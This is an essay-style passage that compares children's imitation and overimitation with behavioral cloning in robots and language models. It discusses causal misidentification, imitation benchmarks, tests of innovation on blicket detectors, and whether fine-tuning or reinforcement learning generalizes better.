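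This difference also has a physical side. A child who watches an adult's arm has to work out how to move their own, which Dupoux and colleagues call the retargeting problem. The child can solve it by matching the movement or by aiming for the same change in the world, which is roughly the choice between imitation and emulation. A language model doesn't face this problem because it reads and writes the same tokens. Robotics engineers often avoid it too, by having people operate the robot directly so that the recording already contains the robot's own motor commands.

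I find this contrast convincing as a description of pretraining, but the claim about motives is harder to test, because almost any copying fits it if unconscious motives count. The evidence on children is also mixed. They copied live demonstrators more than videotaped ones, but five-year-olds copied a bully about as often as a helper, which I would not expect from the skateboarding example.

Byrnes also estimates that current models get about 99% of their competent behavior from imitation. In the supporting example, which Byrnes calls somewhat made-up, an untrained model produces a hard mathematical proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. This rises to 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after outcome-based training on problems with checkable answers. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for 47 of about 49.5 factors of ten, or 95%. But much of that gain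 comes from learning to write intelligible mathematics, and a user may care more about the later rise from one success per thousand attempts to 300. Byrnes thought the estimate might stop holding if outcome-based training grew enough.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that imitation isn't a basic way of learning even for people. According to Web Directions' summary, *Richard Sutton*, he argued that animals and infants learn from consequences and predictions, and that nature doesn't supply them with labeled examples of the right behavior.

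As Sutton points out, a demonstration shows a child what someone else did, while a behavioral cloning record lists the exact output the learner should produce. Dupoux and colleagues also note that infants learning to walk roll and crawl first, rather than beginning by imitating how adults move. But neither point shows that imitation is unimportant once children can handle objects. Children who watched someone open a puzzle box behaved very differently from children who didn't, and the same was true of adults at Edinburgh Zoo.

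On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel later replied that "imitation learning is just short horizon RL" (reinforcement learning), with an episode one token long. This is close to true, but the two can lead to different behavior. In the worked example, if a system earns one point whenever its action matches the demonstrator's and makes the useless poke with probability q, its expected score is 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q). That score is highest when q = 1, so the system would learn to make the poke every time, whereas behavioral cloning settles at 75%. In both cases the score depends on matching the demonstrator, not on opening the box, so describing imitation as reinforcement learning doesn't make it emulation.

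### Whether a clone can outperform its demonstrators

Hillier and colleagues write that imitative models inherently can only recreate the level of their source. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows when this is true and when it isn't.

They start with k experts who face the same inputs and contribute equally to the data. With unlimited data, the clone's probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities. Its expected reward R is therefore the average of their rewards:

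R(clone) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(expertᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(expertᵢ).

An average can't exceed its largest member, so a clone that samples from its learned probabilities never beats the best expert under these assumptions.

Lowering a model's sampling temperature makes its likely actions even more likely. Near zero, the model almost always takes the action with the highest average probability across the experts, in effect a majority vote. If each expert makes different mistakes, the vote filters them out. Even a clone trained on a single expert can outperform that expert if the expert's mistakes are random.

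Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models to predict the text of human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained each model only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, and gave it neither a board nor the rules. They rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500.

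The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data was less diverse, and they found that moves in common positions varied less in that dataset. For the 1000 model, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that the vote helps mainly by removing occasional blunders.

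The same vote makes the puzzle box result worse. Under the usual temperature rule, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, a temperature of 0.5 increases the probability of the useless poke from 75% to 90%. At temperatures near zero, the poke becomes almost certain. Low temperature removes mistakes that demonstrators make separately, but it strengthens habits that most of them share, including useless ones.

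Predicting a demonstrator better doesn't necessarily bring a clone up to the demonstrator's level. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) tested behavioral cloning on the tabletop game Klask, in which players move pegs to hit a ball. When the synthetic demonstrations increased from 80,000 timesteps to 5 million, the clone went from predicting 44% of the variation in the expert's actions to predicting 67%. But it still scored slightly below the expert, by about 0.015 goals per episode, and the gap did not shrink. This is consistent with small errors taking the clone into situations the expert rarely encountered, where the clone makes more errors.

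*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that all experts face the same inputs. A clone can then beat its sources even without a low temperature, if people write more often about what they know. Suppose a chemist answers 90% of chemistry questions and 30% of literary questions correctly, and a novelist does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each gets 60%. If 90% of the answers in each field come from the specialist, a clone gets 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%. If both write equally about everything, it gets 60%, the same as either of them.

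Abreu and colleagues also tested majority voting on a language model, using invented facts. They trained it on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. At temperature zero, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly. As Abreu and colleagues point out, real people often share misconceptions, so voting will usually help less than it did here.

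Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence of new abstract reasoning. Abreu and colleagues describe another route that goes somewhat further, in which a model combines knowledge that no single expert had. For example, if one writer knows where a composer was born and another knows which river runs through that town, a model trained on both could name the river at the composer's birthplace, although neither writer could.

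## Experiments with cloned policies and language models

The best-studied causal mistake in cloned policies is treating an effect of the demonstrator's action as its cause, which is different from overimitation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windshield and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the network with the masked dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, and since the light stays off until the car brakes, the car never starts braking.

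### Causal misidentification

De Haan and colleagues use the term causal misidentification for a policy's reliance on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but does not cause it. They tested for it in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games, including Pong. In the games, some clones saw the ordinary screen and others saw the same screen with a number in the corner showing the previous action. Both kinds predicted the actions in new demonstrations almost perfectly. But when they played, the clones that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the demonstrator's actions better.

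De Haan and colleagues also reproduced results from Wang and colleagues' driving experiment in the video game GTA-V, in which some clones received the car's recent path.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on new recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 ± 1.8 | 1.3 ± 0.8 |
| Collisions | 6.5 ± 5.7 | 3.4 ± 2.6 |

History improved prediction but nearly halved the distance. However, the collision figures vary a lot, and the comparison doesn't isolate what in the history caused the harm. The result is consistent with causal misidentification but doesn't prove it.

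Training doesn't reveal the mistake because it estimates the wrong quantity. Behavioral cloning estimates p(A | X), the probability of action A when the demonstrator is in situation X. In the recordings, the probability of braking when the light is on is close to 1. If a mechanic switched the light on by hand, the driver would ignore it, and the probability of braking would stay at its usual level, perhaps 10%. De Haan and colleagues write this second quantity as p(A | do(X)), where "do" means that someone has set X from outside. The difference matters only once the clone drives, because its own earlier actions then determine whether the light is on.

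Their remedy needs information that the recordings don't contain. They train one policy while hiding random subsets of its n inputs, so that it learns to act with any of the 2ⁿ possible subsets. They then look for the best subset, either by asking the demonstrator what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions, or by letting the policy act and measuring its reward. The reward version is a bit like a child leaving out the poke to see whether the puzzle box still opens. Unlike plain behavioral cloning, it uses results to choose among policies.

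If automatic causal encoding is right, overimitation is a child's mistake about what makes the object work, whereas causal misidentification is a clone's mistake about what made the demonstrator act. A clone that learns to poke the top hole of the puzzle box when the box is closed has not misidentified a cause, because the demonstrator does the same. But if a lamp lit up whenever the stick was in the hole, a clone that learned to poke only when the lamp was lit would be making the brake-light mistake. The overimitating child still gets the sticker, but this clone would never start poking. De Haan and colleagues frame the problem in terms of causal inference rather than psychology, so any comparison with overimitation is an inference from their work.

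### What later robot experiments changed

Cloned policies often learn to repeat the last action, a form of causal misidentification that Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Suppose a recording of a car at a traffic light contains 100 decisions, and the driver brakes for the first 60 and accelerates for the rest. Given the action just before the recording starts, a policy that always repeats the previous action is right 99 times out of 100, but on the road it would keep braking and never set off.

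Wen and colleagues found signs of this in six simulated movement tasks. They trained a separate network to predict each action from the ones before it, and the clones' actions were easier to predict than the demonstrators' in every task. For a simulated humanoid, the prediction error was about 38 times smaller for the clone. One simulated walker fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same action, and some simulated cheetahs never started moving.

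Many robot policies are now diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, found that these policies depended on their previous actions far less than the demonstrators did, whereas older clones had depended on them more. Torne and colleagues therefore trained policies to predict past actions as well as future ones, and reported that success rates tripled on average. However, *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found no clear benefit from predicting past actions on its own.

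Even a policy trained on the right information can fail. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated robots on entering a seven-digit password with buttons, which requires keeping track of the number of presses. Predicting 50 actions at a time instead of 10 made the policies rely less on accidental features of the demonstrations. The researchers then added a training objective that rewarded the network for representing the number of presses correctly. This improved its accuracy on new demonstrations, but on the robot's own attempts, accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate from 56% to 19%.

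Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the main problem is coverage, because skilled demonstrators produce few of the histories that a robot creates through its own mistakes. This differs from the brake-light example because the training here directed the policy to exactly the information it needed.

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, used a simulator that generates unlimited fresh demonstrations, which rules out a shortage of data. Adding history to the policy's inputs still lowered prediction error but could hurt performance. They leave open two explanations, which are causal misidentification and that a policy with more inputs has more ways to encounter something unfamiliar.

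An experiment with navigation policies favors the second explanation. *MOON* (2026) replaced the history with an equal length of either noise or copies of the current image. Most of the harm remained, which is hard to explain if the policy had been relying on misleading information in the history. The finding that extra information can hurt a clone has held up well, but causal misidentification now looks like only one cause.

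One proposed remedy is for people to add cues to their demonstrations about what guided their decisions. In *CIVIL* (2025), robots taught this way needed fewer demonstrations. This resembles the experiment in which children learned from a demonstrator's "Oops" which action to leave out, although the cues in *CIVIL* concern what the robot should look at.

### The Imitator Game

In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots can copy what a person is trying to do. A robot system receives a video of a person performing a task, such as making tea with a tea bag, and then has to do the task in its own scene. Some models receive a detailed caption instead of the video. The test has four levels, and the robot can copy less of the demonstration directly at each successive level.

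| Level | Change in the robot's scene | Example | Average success on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The same tea bag in the same place | 42% |
| L1 | Different layout | The tea bag has moved | 42% |
| L2 | A different object of the same kind | Loose tea leaves | 39% |
| L3 | An object that works differently | Matcha powder, which needs mixing | 29% |

Unlike most machine-learning researchers, Zhou and colleagues use the psychological terms explicitly. They cite the literature on overimitation and relate their levels to mimicking, emulation, goal-directed imitation and analogy. They add that the terms describe how much of a demonstration the robot reproduces, not how the system works inside.

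The success rates are averages over four models, each trained on paired human and robot recordings and then on ten robot demonstrations of each new task. Zhou and colleagues interpret the drop at L3 as marking the point where current robots fail to carry out an intention by other means. The averages make the evidence for this look stronger than it is, because about two-thirds of the drop from L2 to L3 comes from one model, XSkill, which fell from 56% to 29%, while another stayed at 33%. Each task also had only one substitution per level, so the L3 objects may just have been harder to handle.

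The trials without any robot demonstrations of the new tasks are a purer test of learning from the video. In these, the best model succeeded 13% of the time in simulation and 29% on real robots. The paper's abstract gives a figure below 13% for every model, which roughly matches only the simulation result. Robots can therefore learn something from watching a person, but not reliably.

The Imitator Game tests whether a robot can emulate when copying the movements won't work, whereas Horner and Whiten's puzzle box tested whether observers imitate or emulate when they could do either. None of the game's four levels adds a useless step to the demonstration, so the game can't show whether a robot would overimitate.

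No published experiment seems to vary whether a machine's input shows that a step is useless, as the experiments with clear and opaque boxes did. Training one clone on each box would reveal little, because the cloning loss favors copying the useless poke in both cases. A better test would give one demonstration to a system that can already predict how boxes and sticks behave, then let it try for the reward. A system that dropped the poke only with the clear box would be behaving like the chimpanzees, while one that kept poking in both cases would resemble the children, and researchers would still have to find out why it did so.

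### Tool choice and blicket detectors

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik tested their view of language models as "imitation engines" with two sets of experiments on models from 2022 and 2023. In one, the participant had to achieve a goal without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass. The options were a teapot with a round base, a stove, and a ruler, which people associate with a compass. The researchers called choosing the teapot "innovation". In the "imitation" version, they asked which object goes best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler.

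| | "Imitation" (associated object) | "Innovation" (useful object) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults (30) | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3–7 (42) | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for this kind of innovation, which was reasonable for the weaker models. The oldest OpenAI model scored far below the 33% expected from guessing, so it systematically chose the wrong object. But GPT-4 scored only about nine points below the children, a difference of less than two standard errors. Also, choosing the object that goes with a compass tests association. Neither version of the task includes a demonstration, so neither measures imitation or emulation in the comparative psychologists' sense.

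The other experiments used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects ("blickets") are on it. The machine follows either a disjunctive rule, where any one blicket is enough, or a conjunctive rule, where it takes a combination. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by playing with a virtual version. Yiu and colleagues described the children's tests and results to ChatGPT, PaLM and LaMDA, and the models failed to infer the right kind of rule. Behavioral cloning and two reinforcement learning algorithms also struggled. Some language models cited the researchers' own published papers as the source of their answers, which shows how easily a well-known test can end up in training data.

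Newer models do much better. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) renamed the blickets "nexioms" and let adults and language models choose their own tests on four objects. Success required identifying both the nexioms and the rule.

| | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
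| gpt-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| deepseek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| deepseek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 outscored the average adult on both rules. When it solved the conjunctive problem, it needed about as many tests as successful adults (10.4 versus 11.2). Samiei and colleagues chose their "top" humans for their perfect scores, so no model could have beaten that group, but they emphasize that even strong models scored below it on conjunctive rules.

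These results don't settle the comparison with children, because the human participants were all adults. Adults are worse than young children at spotting conjunctive rules when they can only watch. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which language models had the same bias toward disjunctive rules as adults. Samiei and colleagues also found that, under the conjunctive rule, 69% of the adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests.

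The claim that models copy but do not innovate is false as a general statement about AI systems. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The model could not have copied the result from existing text, because mathematicians had not found it.

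Yiu and colleagues made a narrower claim about what systems can learn from the statistics of text and images. They allowed that reinforcement learning might come closer to truth-seeking, although the algorithms they tested were very limited. OpenAI has used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models since 2024, and the model that disproved the conjecture was probably trained this way too. If so, its success is weak evidence about what pretraining alone can do, but much better evidence that a system that starts by predicting human text can go on to discover things no human had written.

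### Worked solutions and outcome-based training

After pretraining, developers can train a language model further on worked solutions. This is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it uses the same loss as behavioral cloning. They can instead train the model on outcomes, which is a form of reinforcement learning (RL). Comparing the two methods on the same model is probably the closest that language-model research comes to comparing copying actions with pursuing results. The researchers mostly write about memorizing and generalizing, so the connection to imitation and emulation is an inference.

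In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu and colleagues changed the rules between training and testing. In a card game, for example, the jack, queen and king might all count as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Models with outcome-based training still performed well under new rules, while models trained only on solutions kept applying the old ones. The researchers found the same pattern when they changed the images given to the models instead of the rules.

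However, the models with outcome-based training had first learned from worked solutions. Chu and colleagues found that the models needed this step to produce answers in a stable format. Their experiment therefore compares copying alone with copying followed by practice, a bit like comparing a child who has only watched someone open the box with one who has watched and then tried it many times.

Later researchers have questioned how general the result is. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues' training solutions did not include long written reasoning, and argues that generalization depends on the data, the training procedure and the model. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning with suitable data can match or beat reinforcement learning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts the gap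 for models that handle images, but tries to close it by filtering the training data.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argued that the usual comparison may be uneven, because a model generates many attempts during reinforcement learning and so may learn from far more correct solutions than a fine-tuned model sees. Using Qwen models, they found that fine-tuning generalized much better when they gave both methods the same number of correct solutions. When they matched the total number of attempts instead, fine-tuning did as well as reinforcement learning, and it did better when they also mixed data sources carefully.

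This is good evidence that the cloning loss doesn't itself prevent generalization. But it doesn't show that copying a demonstrator is as good as learning from results, because someone has to check which attempts have correct answers. A model trained on successful attempts copies actions that were selected for their results, so this kind of training separates action from result less cleanly than the psychologists' categories do.

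The closest parallel to overimitation in this research comes from *SFT or RL?* (2025), in which Chen and colleagues trained models to reason about images. Fine-tuning on an expert model's solutions produced what they call "pseudo reasoning paths". These looked like the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning, but often contained mistakes and long, hesitant, uninformative steps. Fine-tuning taught the models the format of reasoning and often made later reinforcement learning less effective. Chen and colleagues call the resulting reasoning "imitative", but the comparison with overimitation is again an inference.

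A model that writes "let me check that again" and then checks nothing seems to have copied a step without its function, which resembles overimitation. But unlike the poke into the clear puzzle box, which was plainly useless, the sentence might still make the model more likely to notice an error later. To find out, researchers would have to delete such steps and see whether the answers changed.
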